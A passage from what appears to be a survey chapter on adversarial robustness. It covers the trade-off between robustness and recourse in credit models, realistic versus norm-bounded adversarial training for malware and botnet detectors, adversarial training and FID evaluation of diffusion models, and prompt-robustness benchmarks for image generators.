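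Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, tested how much this matters. They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on data about 1,000 German credit applicants, 48,842 people in an income dataset, and 18,876 criminal defendants. Budgets ranged from 0 (ordinary training) to 0.3. They then ran several recourse programs and measured the L2 distance from each person's file to the suggested one and the share of suggestions that changed the decision.

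Recourse required larger changes under the adversarially trained models on all three datasets, and the difference grew with the budget. The share of successful suggestions fell to about zero on average for budgets above 0.2, though the programs searched with limited resources and may have missed changes that would have led to approval. Large budgets can also make a model give everyone the same answer, so that no suggestion can work, as happened with some networks in the Lending Club experiments.

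Krishna and colleagues describe the trade-off as inherent, but their theorem for linear models only limits how far the two costs can differ. It does not establish which is higher, so the evidence for the increase comes from the experiments, only one of which uses lending data.

Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, blame the fixed budget. In *adaptive* training, each example has its own budget, which grows when an attack on that example fails and shrinks when one succeeds. The related max-margin method pushes the decision boundary away from examples the model classifies correctly. Hardy and colleagues compared these two methods with ordinary training and with PGD training at four fixed budgets from 0.05 to 0.2. They used the income dataset and two credit datasets, one covering 9,871 home-equity borrowers and the other, from a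 credit-scoring competition, covering 150,000 people. For each model, they generated recourse for 1,000 rejected people.

Recourse took less effort under adaptive training than under training with a fixed budget, and max-margin training added almost no effort compared with an ordinary model. The max-margin models were more robust than ordinary ones, but less robust than the fixed-budget models within the budgets those models were trained for. The title's claim therefore fits max-margin training best.

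Hardy and colleagues find it surprising that a model can become more robust without making recourse harder. Part of the explanation may be that they measured robustness on everyone but recourse only on people the model had rejected. In the competition data, 93 per cent of people belong to the favourable class, so the robustness score mostly reflects how hard it is to turn an approval into a rejection. No applicant wants to do that, and a lender gains little from preventing it. This explanation works less well for the home-equity data, where the two classes are almost equal in size.

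Both studies also measure recourse by distance, which does not distinguish a false income from a real one. A greater distance to approval helps the lender if applicants would reach approval by lying, but hurts both sides if they would reach it by paying off debt. *From Search To Sampling* (2025) tries to keep bank customers from gaming the score by favouring advice that makes their files resemble those of people with good outcomes. But by Miller and colleagues' argument, applicants can achieve that resemblance without becoming better borrowers.

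In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen (2026) build recourse into training, so that the steps that would get an applicant approved by the model are plausible and involve only fields that people can change. They report that this also makes models more robust to attack, which is evidence against an inherent conflict between robustness and recourse. But an applicant who follows plausible advice may still be no more likely to repay.

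## Malware and botnet detection as a test of norm-bounded training

Loan applicants and card fraudsters choose some of the values that the model reads. A malware (malicious software) writer instead submits a program, from which the detector computes a list of features, such as which outside functions the program imports. Researchers can therefore train a detector on altered feature lists, which are quick to generate, and then attack it with altered, working programs. This tests whether training against a convenient threat model protects against realistic attacks.

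### Changing a vector and changing a program

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the *problem space* and the set of feature vectors the *feature space*. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its vector x = φ(z). An image's features are its pixels, so a new vector is also a new image. For programs, φ usually has no inverse, because different programs can share a vector and many vectors match no program. Suppose that one feature counts the functions a program imports, and that others are 1 or 0 depending on whether it imports a particular function. No program has a vector in which five of those features are 1 but the count is three. The mapping is not differentiable either, so PGD can find an adversarial vector but has no gradient that leads back to a change in the program.

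Even a vector that obeys such rules may be out of the attacker's reach. Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint on the altered object:

- *Available transformations* are the changes the attacker is able to make. An attacker might be able to add to a program but not remove anything, for example.
- *Preserved semantics* means that the altered program still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the definition relies on a set of tests that both must pass.
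- *Plausibility* means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it, which is hard to check automatically.
- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the alteration survives whatever happens before the model sees the object, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Meeting these constraints usually changes more features than the attacker intended. If the attacker wants the vector x + δ, the altered program will have the vector x + δ + η, where η is the *side-effect features*. Pierazzi and colleagues compare η with the projection step in PGD, but η is harder to calculate than a clipped pixel because it generally cannot be known before the program is altered.

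They also prove that an altered program can fool the model only if some vector that obeys the feature-space constraints can fool it too. A detector that resisted all such vectors would therefore resist every altered program, which is a good argument for training on vectors. Norm-bounded training does not cover all of them, because a norm ball can leave out working programs whose features differ a lot from the original's.

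### Three tasks, with cheap and realistic training examples

An early comparison, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), found that adversarial training was the only one of four defences that did not do worse on malware than on images. It was still unclear how realistic the training examples had to be. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this on seven datasets from three tasks in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). Within each task, they used the same number of training examples from unrealistic attacks as from realistic ones.

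- In text classification, DistilBERT, a small language model that is now outdated, sorted film reviews, tweets and news stories. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, introduces typing errors. The realistic ones, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms.
- In botnet detection, a neural network looked for traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. PGD was the unrealistic attack, and none of its examples obeyed the rules that link the features of network traffic. All the examples from the realistic attack, FENCE, did.
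- In malware detection, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) classified Windows programs. The realistic attack, AIMED, alters the program file and checks that the result still works. The unrealistic ones were PGD and two versions of MoEvA2, a genetic search like the one in TabularBench, with and without rules for the features.

The table shows robust accuracy (%) under the realistic attacks. The unrealistic examples come from DeepWordBug for text and PGD for the other tasks. The realistic ones come from TextFooler, FENCE and AIMED.

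| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News stories | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| News stories | PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
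| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

On text, training on unrealistic examples gave 12 to 56 per cent of the improvement from training on realistic ones. Training on TextFooler examples also protected the model against PWWS, an attack not used in that training. How realistic these attacks are is debatable, though. *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (Dyrmishi, 2024) reports a later survey of 378 people in which existing text attacks proved impractical wherever a person reads the altered text.

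The botnet results are the best evidence in this study for a common threat model. PGD uses no knowledge of network traffic, yet training on its examples stopped every FENCE attack. It also worsened the ranking of clean traffic less than FENCE training did. On Virut, the ROC AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.788 with PGD training and to 0.719 with FENCE training.

However, the robust score has the same weakness as TabularBench's, since a model that flagged all traffic would also score 100 per cent. A count of false alarms would expose such a model, but Dyrmishi and colleagues do not report one, even though less than 1 per cent of the training examples were botnet traffic. The Rbot detector was also poor before any attack, with a ROC AUC of 0.635.

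On malware, training on examples that took little compute to generate barely improved robustness. PGD training raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, or about six of the roughly 1,070 programs in the test, and both versions of MoEvA2 lowered it slightly. The failure of the constrained version is more informative because all of its examples obeyed the known feature constraints, much like the attacks on loan files in TabularBench, yet this did not guarantee that a working program existed. TabularBench's malware models almost fully withstood feature-space attacks without adversarial training, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that they would withstand altered programs.

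### Direction, distance and the features that change

For text and malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues used four times as many unrealistic examples, which take less computation to generate, but robust accuracy never reached the level that realistic examples gave. They conclude that the kind of example matters more than the number. They also compare the attacks in three ways.

The first comparison is between the directions in which the two attacks move an example. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The average similarity between the low-compute and realistic attacks was about 0.9 for text, 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and 0.39 for malware.

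The study also measures *aggressiveness*, the distance an attack moves an example divided by the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants. PGD's malware examples averaged 0.02 and AIMED's averaged 42.26. The listed standard deviations, 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, appear to be swapped. If so, a few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average. A larger norm budget would not have closed the gap, because PGD's malware examples moved no further once the budget exceeded 0.1.

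The third comparison covers which features each attack changed. On the Neris data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, a count of bytes sent. On malware, PGD changed almost every feature, MoEvA2 changed a small group, and AIMED changed a pattern of features that differed from both.

This explains the failure on malware better than the difference between text and botnets. The two text attacks matched closely in direction and aggressiveness, but training on DeepWordBug examples only partly protected against TextFooler. On Neris, FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD did (0.49 against 0.12), yet training on PGD examples worked perfectly against FENCE. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the partial result on text to coverage, since TextFooler's examples were more widely spread than DeepWordBug's. With only three tasks, it is hard to tell which of these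 properties matters most.

The training methods also differed. The botnet models learned from new adversarial examples throughout training, as in the min-max method. The malware model learned from a fixed set of 1,500 adversarial examples. It was a random forest, which has no gradients, so these examples came from running PGD on a separate neural network. The difference between the botnet and malware results may be partly due to these training methods.

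### What realistic examples cost

Training on realistic examples would be the obvious choice if they were cheap. The table gives the average time to generate one.

| Task | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | TextFooler, 0.7 s | 4.7 |
| Botnet | PGD, 0.12 s | FENCE, 0.95 s | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD, 0.002 s | AIMED, 45.3 s | 22,650 |

At these speeds, generating 1,500 malware examples takes 3 seconds with PGD and almost 19 hours with AIMED. Min-max training needs new examples on every pass through the data, and one pass over the roughly 6,150 malicious programs in the training set would take more than three days with AIMED. MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example and produced no benefit.

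The labour involved is harder to measure. PGD comes with standard software libraries, while MoEvA2 needs an expert to write the rules for the features. Attacks on real malware have to run in an isolated environment so that they do not infect the researchers' machines. A defender needs thousands of examples, but an attacker has much less work to do because one successful program may be enough. In these experiments, the attacker needed at most four attempts on average to get one.

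### When unrealistic examples protect more widely

AIMED training did well on malware, but Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the trained detector only against AIMED. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, show why testing against a single attack matters. They trained linear models, decision trees and neural networks to recognise malicious Android apps, then attacked them with two realistic methods: PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which uses none.

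On DREBIN, a large feature set whose values are mostly zero, a neural network trained on apps produced by PK-Greedy, a realistic attack, gained 63.6 per cent robustness against PK-Greedy but only 0.3 per cent against EvadeDroid. When trained on JSMA, an unrealistic attack that changes feature values directly, it gained 59.3 per cent against PK-Greedy and 48.4 per cent against EvadeDroid. A definition of robustness based on a single realistic attack can therefore be as misleading as one based on a norm ball.

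The choice of features changed this result. On RAMDA, a smaller and denser feature set, a neural network trained on EvadeDroid's apps resisted both realistic attacks well. Bostani and colleagues also found that neural networks often became more robust as the share of adversarial examples in training grew. This casts doubt on Dyrmishi and colleagues' claim that if a small number of unrealistic examples doesn't help, adding more won't either.

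Training on unrealistic examples reduced performance on clean apps more than training on realistic ones, at least for simple models. Bostani and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms. On RAMDA, a linear model's F1 score fell from 71.3 to 51.8 per cent after PGD training, but only to 70.9 after PK-Greedy training. The neural network lost only about a point with either method. A developer with a neural network might reasonably start with unrealistic examples, which are easier to generate, and test the result against several realistic attacks. With a linear model, this approach risks a larger drop in performance on clean apps.

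### Detectors that have to keep up with new malware

Malware also changes when nobody is targeting a particular detector, because malware writers keep producing new kinds. This gradual change in the data is called *concept drift*. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied both problems together in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, using Windows malware from 2024. Each month, 27 to 50 per cent of the malware families had not appeared the month before. They trained their detector on programs collected between March and May, plus 500 labelled programs from the latest month, then tested it on the following month's malware. They repeated this for five months.

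The detector turns each program into an image and classifies it with a network first trained on photographs. Because the input is an image, Li and colleagues could use PGD with the CIFAR-10 benchmark's budget of 8/255. Their second attack, MalGuise, alters the program itself and keeps it working. The table shows the share of previously detected malware that evaded the detector after each attack, the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught, and the time each monthly update took.

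| Adversarial training | PGD success (%) | MalGuise success (%) | Unaltered malware caught (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| PGD, budget 2/255 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 0.90 |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

The two detectors that best resisted altered programs tied for the lowest score under PGD, the same as the undefended detector. Anyone choosing by PGD score would pick the detector with a budget of 8/255. Compared with the fourth detector in the table, it misses more unaltered malware and lets through about twice as many altered programs. Failing completely under PGD may also be harmless here, because the attacker has to submit a program and cannot edit the image directly. PGD makes small changes to every pixel, while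 MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places, like stickers on a road sign.

Realistic training also took a manageable amount of time when Li and colleagues limited it to new malware. Altering the older programs as well took 17.66 of the 18.4 hours in the last row and more than halved the share of unaltered malware detected.

These results come from one unusual detector, which stopped 87 per cent of MalGuise's programs even without a defence. The same attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against a detector that reads raw bytes. The tests used only malware that all nine models had caught, which left between 54 and 541 programs per test. MalGuise's success rate varied so much from month to month that the difference between 12.9 and 10.2 per cent means little. Li and colleagues suggest running a PGD-trained detector alongside a MalGuise-trained one and flagging anything that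 either flags, but they have not tested this, and it could raise more false alarms.

Other recent work supports treating drift and deliberate attack as separate problems. *REPLICANT* (2026) followed detectors over three years and found that updating them on new samples did little against attackers, while adversarial training did little against drift. Simply combining the two lost some robustness, but the study reports that its own method of combining them kept most of the benefits of each. *TIF* (2025) trains Android detectors to cope with drift, but it tests only natural change and leaves deliberate attacks to future work, so its results don't show robustness to an attacker.

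*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a public benchmark for Android malware detectors with separate tracks for altered feature vectors, altered apps and drift. For the drift track, developers train on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and test on four later sets of 25,000, the last from 2021 and 2022. Scores within a track are comparable, but a company that wants one detector has to decide how much weight to give each track.

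## Training image generators against perturbed inputs

Researchers who apply adversarial training to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in steps, have to change both what the network learns to output and how they score it. With a malware detector, they can count how many verdicts stay correct under attack, but image generation has no single right answer, since two very different pictures of a bedroom may both be good.

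### Predicting noise instead of a label

During training, the program adds random noise to an image x to get z = x + σn, where σ is the noise level and n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each colour value. (Many models also scale down x as the noise grows, which does not affect the argument below.) The network receives z and σ and outputs f(z), its estimate of n. The loss is the squared error ‖f(z) − n‖². To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the estimated noise, often over 1,000 steps.

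In training, the generator's correct output is a list of random numbers, drawn anew each time. There is no correct output during generation because there is no original image under the noise, so robust accuracy is undefined.

A developer can reintroduce labels by building a classifier on top of the generator. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, froze a diffusion model and trained a small classifier on its internal features. One version classified 73 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 39 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack. These figures warrant caution because the same version scored 44 per cent under APGD and 56 per cent under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes APGD, so it should never give a higher score on the same images. The scores also measure only the classifier, not the pictures that the generator would make.

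### Why the output has to change with the input

Adversarial training of a classifier asks for the same answer before and after the attack. Suppose an attacker adds δ to the noisy image. The result is

z + δ = x + σn + δ = x + σ(n + δ/σ)

so the correct noise estimate for the same clean image is now n + δ/σ. Take a colour value of 0.50, with σ = 0.2 and n = 1, so that its noisy value is 0.70. If the attacker adds 0.04, the value becomes 0.74, and the noise that separates it from 0.50 is 0.24/0.2 = 1.2. A network that still answers 1 implies a clean value of 0.74 − 0.2 = 0.54, which leaves the attacker's whole change in the picture.

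A function is *invariant* if its output stays the same when its input changes in a given way, and *equivariant* if its output changes in step with the input. A noise predictor should be equivariant so that the clean image it implies, z − σf(z), can be invariant. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target of the robustness claim is this implied image rather than the network's output.

The rule can't hold for changes of every size. A large enough δ can turn any noisy image into any other, so a network that followed the rule for every δ would imply the same clean image for every input, and the generator could make only one picture. As with classifiers, the perturbation budget must be small enough that the altered input still corresponds to the original image.

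### Scoring a set of pictures with FID

Researchers usually score generators with the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which dates from 2017. A program runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image-classification network, and records the network's internal features for each image. It then computes the mean μ of the features in each set and their covariance Σ, which records how much they vary and which of them vary together:

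FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Two sets with means of 4 and 5 and standard deviations of 2 and 3 have an FID of 1 + 1 = 2. Lower is better, and FID is zero only when the means and covariances match.

Noise, blur and a lack of variety all tend to raise FID. But because FID compares whole sets of images, a few very bad pictures among 50,000 barely change the score, and a generator that copied its training images would get an almost perfect one.

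In *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 model to give the same noise estimate with and without a perturbation. Its FID was 356.9, far worse than the 7.2 from ordinary training. In a simpler test, where the training data were points close to a plane in three dimensions, a model trained this way generated points well away from the plane.

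### Errors that build up during sampling

In ordinary training, the network sees real images with fresh noise. During generation, each step receives the output of the step before, which already contains small errors, and these can accumulate. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, use adversarial training to reduce this mismatch. Training on the exact inputs that arise during generation would take too much computation. Since those inputs should lie close to the ordinary ones, the researchers train on the worst inputs nearby:

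min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(z + δ) − (n + δ/σ)‖² ]

This is the standard min-max objective with the shifted noise as its target. Wang and colleagues derive it from robust optimisation over distributions of inputs. They prove that some perturbation, probably a small one, represents the mismatch. They then replace that perturbation with the worst one in a norm ball. This worst case may never occur during generation, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

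The method reduces the computation PGD requires by getting the gradients for both the parameters and δ from one backward pass. It updates both at once, three or five times for each batch of images. Each update takes about as much computation as one in ordinary training. The method ran 2.6 times as fast as a PGD version with the same number of updates, and its images were about as good or better.

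Wang and colleagues further trained ADM, a pretrained diffusion model, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They compared the result with the original model, a copy given the same amount of ordinary further training, and ADM-IP, an earlier method that adds random perturbations. The table gives the FID for one standard sampler at each number of steps.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 5 steps | CIFAR-10, 10 | CIFAR-10, 50 | ImageNet, 5 steps | ImageNet, 10 | ImageNet, 50 |
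|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.99 | 22.62 | 4.55 | 76.92 | 27.63 | 5.30 |
| Ordinary further training | 36.91 | 21.94 | 4.34 | 78.87 | 27.82 | 5.26 |
| ADM-IP | 47.57 | 20.09 | 3.42 | 67.12 | 22.60 | 3.83 |
| Adversarial training | 37.15 | 15.88 | 3.34 | 45.65 | 19.18 | 4.01 |

Adversarial training had the best score in four of the six columns and was close to the best in the other two. Ordinary further training changed little, so the gains did not come from extra computation. With fewer steps, each step is larger and the mismatch grows. This fits the large gains at 5 steps on ImageNet and at 10 steps on both datasets, but not the lack of any gain at 5 steps on CIFAR-10.

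ADM-IP perturbs the input but still trains the network to predict the original noise n, which by the derivation above is the wrong answer. It nevertheless beat ordinary training in five of the six columns, perhaps because small random perturbations do little harm. If the perturbation is random and a tenth as large as the noise, the best estimate of n is the total noise divided by 1.01, so the network learns an answer that is only about 1 per cent too small. Training for an unchanged output is always an error, but the damage depends on the size of the perturbation and on whether an attacker chose its direction.

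The researchers also trained a text-to-image model that generates images in only a few steps. Its FID at 8 steps fell from 12.62 to 10.68, and its images matched their prompts about as well as before.

All these scores measure the quality of unattacked pictures. Briglia and colleagues point out that, despite the "better adversarial robustness" in its title, the study demonstrates neither resistance to attacks nor tolerance of noisy training data. The word "adversarial" is ambiguous in this field, too. *ADT* (2025) tackles the same mismatch with "adversarial" training that involves no perturbed inputs. It trains the generator against a discriminator, a second network whose output pushes the generated pictures towards the training data.

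### Noisy training data

Briglia and colleagues have a different aim. Collections of images from the web contain corrupted files, and a model trained on them learns to reproduce the corruption. Their loss is, in the notation used above,

‖f(z) − n‖² + λ · ‖f(z + δ) − (f(z) + δ/σ)‖²

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The shift in the target is the same as in Wang and colleagues' objective. The difference is that the second term compares the perturbed output with the network's own output on the unperturbed input, much as TRADES does for classifiers, while Wang and colleagues compare it with the true noise, as in PGD training.

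The attack uses a single FGSM step from a random starting point to search for the δ that changes the network's output most. The loss penalises deviations from the correct change, so the attack does not directly maximise the loss. The perturbation budget is large at high noise levels, where each colour value can move by about as much as the noise typically moves it, and shrinks as the noise decreases.

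The researchers trained models from scratch on three datasets: CIFAR-10, CelebA (faces) and LSUN Bedroom. For the noisy versions of these datasets, they added random noise to 90 per cent of the images without identifying them to the model. They always computed FID against clean images. "Ordinary" refers to a standard diffusion model.

| Training data | Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | LSUN Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
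| Clean | Ordinary | 7.2 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| Clean | Adversarial | 28.7 | 19.8 | 57.1 |
| Noise of 0.1 | Ordinary | 58.1 | 54.9 | 53.8 |
| Noise of 0.1 | Adversarial | 24.7 | 14.5 | 44.1 |
| Noise of 0.2 | Ordinary | 102.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| Noise of 0.2 | Adversarial | 24.8 | 16.5 | 44.3 |

Adversarial training helped on every dataset when the data was noisy, but it multiplied FID by four to six when the data was clean. Briglia and colleagues call this increase slight and argue that the pictures look smoother, with less background clutter. They may be right about the pictures, but the clutter is part of the photographs the model is supposed to imitate, and they acknowledge that fine detail can be lost too. On all three datasets, the adversarially trained model even scored better after training on noisy images than on clean ones, which suggests that the method smooths too much when there is no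 noise to remove.

The difference in perturbation budgets may explain why clean quality fell here but improved for Wang and colleagues. They limited perturbations to an L2 distance of 2.5, or about 0.045 per colour value if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, far below Briglia and colleagues' limit at high noise. They also started from a well-trained model. The two studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish the cause.

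The perturbations have to be adversarial for the method to work well. On CIFAR-10, random perturbations gave a worse FID than ordinary training at a noise level of 0.1 (79.2 against 58.1) and a better one at 0.2 (68.0 against 102.7), although the paper describes the random version as far better than the baselines. Adversarial training took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. Using it for only the last 100 passes through the CelebA data saved most of the extra time, but gave FIDs of 23.3 and 25.8 at the two noise levels, compared with 14.5 and 16.5 for the full method.

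Another way to handle noisy data is to tell the program which images are noisy and by how much. Briglia and colleagues tested such a method without reliable information about the noise, and its FID on noisy CIFAR-10 was between 94 and 110. The test was harsh, since in one version the labels marking images as clean or noisy were wrong 90 per cent of the time. The result supports adversarial training when reliable information about the noise is unavailable, but it does not show which method is better when that information is available.

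### What other scores catch

The *inception score* is an older measure that uses the same classification network as FID. It is higher when the network classifies each picture confidently and when the set of pictures covers many classes, but it does not compare them with real images. When the LSUN Bedroom training data became noisy, the ordinary model generated noisy bedrooms, yet its inception score improved from 2.31 to 4.08 while its FID worsened from 9.9 to 95.9.

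Researchers can measure error exactly if they construct the data themselves. The 2025 version of *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* calls FID a proxy for this reason. Briglia and colleagues reduced photographs of butterflies to combinations of 25 basic patterns and trained models only on these simplified images. The error of a generated picture is then its distance from the nearest combination of the patterns. Adversarial training did about as well as ordinary training with clean data and much better with noisy data. Unlike FID, this measure can detect leftover noise in a single picture, but it does not account for variety, so a generator that repeatedly produced one perfect butterfly would have no error.

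Briglia and colleagues looked for copying by comparing 50,000 generated pictures with the CIFAR-10 training images. Adversarial training produced fewer near-duplicates. Some of that difference may come from smoothing, since a blurred copy is less similar to its original than a sharp one.

They also attacked the models during generation, changing the half-finished picture at some or all of the 1,000 steps. When a one-step attack altered a quarter of the steps on CIFAR-10, FID was 49.8 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the adversarially trained one. When it altered every step, the scores were 243.4 and 127.7. PGD attacks gave similar results.

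The FID of 19.3 is better than the 28.7 that the adversarially trained model scored with no attack. If both figures come from the same model, the attack improved its pictures by this measure, perhaps because the disturbance restored some of the missing texture. FID can therefore hide damage, and a more informative test would also compare each attacked picture with the one the model would have made without the attack. The threat model is also artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who can alter the half-finished picture a thousand times already controls the computer and could replace the finished picture.

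The claim that adversarial training allows faster generation also depends on what the model is compared with. With 300 steps instead of 1,000, the adversarially trained model had an FID of 37.9 and the ordinary one 224.4. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model reached 22.6 in 10 steps. The ordinary model's poor score at 300 steps was therefore probably due more to how the program skipped steps than to a lack of robustness.

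### Altered source images in editing models

Image-editing models start from a picture that the user supplies, so an attacker can alter that picture in advance. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) tested several such models, all now outdated. For models that produce a variation of a picture, the test set paired each of 100 photographs with five prompts. The attack could change each colour value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was designed to distort the signals inside one chosen part of the model.

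The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CLIP score measures how well the edited picture matches the prompt. SSIM measures how structurally similar the edited picture is to the edit of the unaltered photograph, where 1 means identical.

| Source image | CLIP score | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.74 | 1.000 | 167.9 |
| Random noise | 34.18 | 0.198 | 179.0 |
| Attack on the image encoder | 33.82 | 0.226 | 172.5 |
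| Attack on the denoising network | 29.89 | 0.076 | 206.3 |

Random noise cut SSIM to 0.198 but hardly changed the CLIP score, because the edits were different pictures that still matched their prompts. A good edit can have a low SSIM simply because it is a different picture. The CLIP score, however, would stay high even if the model ignored the user's photograph and drew something new from the prompt. The attack on the encoder lowered SSIM slightly less than random noise did. Only the attack on the denoising network, the part that predicts the noise, clearly worsened all three scores.

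FID is a weak measure in this test. With so few pictures, the score is high even for unaltered photographs, and for Stable Diffusion 1.4 the attack on the encoder gave a slightly better FID (172.7) than no attack (174.5).

Someone editing a photograph would probably care most about whether the parts that should stay the same did, and none of the three scores measures this. A criterion for editing could require those parts to stay the same when the source changes slightly. That is an invariance requirement, even though the noise predictor inside the model must still be equivariant. Adversarial training might help, but Wang and colleagues tested it on pictures generated from noise or text, and Briglia and colleagues only on pictures generated from noise.

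Some people want these attacks to succeed. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023) defines an adversarial example for a diffusion model as a real image with a small change that raises the model's training loss, and uses such changes to stop people from imitating an artist's paintings. In this case the artist is the attacker. A generator that resisted the changes would be more robust by every score in this section, but it would also make the artist's paintings easier to imitate.

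## Image generators judged by what their pictures show

FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it doesn't detect when a picture shows two dogs instead of the dog and cat the prompt asked for. A picture's content matters to the person who typed the prompt, to anyone an unwanted picture would harm, to artists whose work it imitates, and to viewers who want to know whether a machine made it. Each of these groups needs a different property to stay stable.

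| Criterion | What must stay stable | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt robustness | The objects, numbers and positions the user asked for | The spelling and wording of the prompt |
| Content removal | The absence of the removed content | The prompt and anything else an attacker can feed the model |
| Protection of artworks | The failure of attempts to imitate or edit the work | Compression, resizing or cleaning of the protected picture |
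| Marks on generated images | The detector's verdict | Editing that leaves the picture looking as good as before |

### Misspelt and reworded prompts

In *MetaLogic*, Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested image generators with pairs of prompts that mean the same thing, such as "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat". They generated a picture from each prompt and compared the two using Florence-2, an object-detection model, which listed the objects in each picture and, where the prompts specified positions, their arrangement. In a test with 1,600 pictures, the pairs failed to match 59 per cent of the time for Flux.dev and 71 per cent for DALL-E 3, both released before 2025.

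These rates probably exaggerate the problem. One group of prompts has the form "It is not the case that there is no cat and no dog", which is true of a picture with only a cat and of one with only a dog, so two correct pictures can count as a mismatch. Shen and colleagues noticed this difficulty with "or" and rewrote those prompts, but the negated prompts still have it. Their printed template for counting also pairs "a cat and two dogs" with "two cats and a dog", though an example elsewhere in the paper is correct. For plain "and" prompts without positions, Flux.dev's mismatch rate was only 21 per cent.

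The published mismatch rates do not subtract differences that arise by chance. A generator starts from random noise, so two pictures may differ even when they are made from an identical prompt. A generator would also pass the test if it drew the same wrong picture twice. Detector errors are a smaller concern, since about 90 per cent of the mismatches that the researchers checked by hand were real.

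In *Imag-Eval*, Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026) had 14 people check six generators' pictures against the prompts in their benchmark. The benchmark has 1,140 prompts, some with typos and synonyms added. When a picture had to include written text, typos in the prompt usually moved that text further from what the prompt specified. In 30 per cent of the inspected failures, the generator had written a different misspelling from the one requested.

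Here the generator has to copy the misspelling to meet the benchmark. That makes sense for the words on a sign, but a user who asks for a "brid" on a branch wants a bird. The same prompt can therefore contain some misspellings that should change the picture and others that should not.

People also caught faults that an object detector would miss, such as a person with an extra arm. When Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque tried to automate this check, their automatic judge rarely agreed with people more than 70 per cent of the time. On prompts that tested every skill at once, Gemini 3.1 Flash led on four of seven skills, but 32 per cent of its pictures had missing parts, impossible arrangements or similar faults. The human judgements have weaknesses too, because the file names showed annotators which generator had made each picture.

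*STRICT* (2025), a benchmark for pictures of text, tried eight ways of asking for a scanned document and found no significant difference in performance. Edits chosen to cause errors can do more damage. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) searched for the character edits that most changed the output of the text encoder, the part of a generator that turns a prompt into numbers. With two edits per caption, SDXL, a generator from 2023, drew completely different pictures for two of the five captions shown. Five captions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show why a test has to specify whether its typos are accidental or chosen by an attacker.

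The scoring formula matters as well. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) measures how well a picture matches its description before and after a change to the prompt, and defines robustness as

(1 − |score before − score after| / score before) × 100%

A good generator whose match score falls from 0.30 to 0.27 gets 90 per cent. A poor one that stays at 0.15 gets 100 per cent, although its pictures match the description much less well.

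### Content that should stay removed

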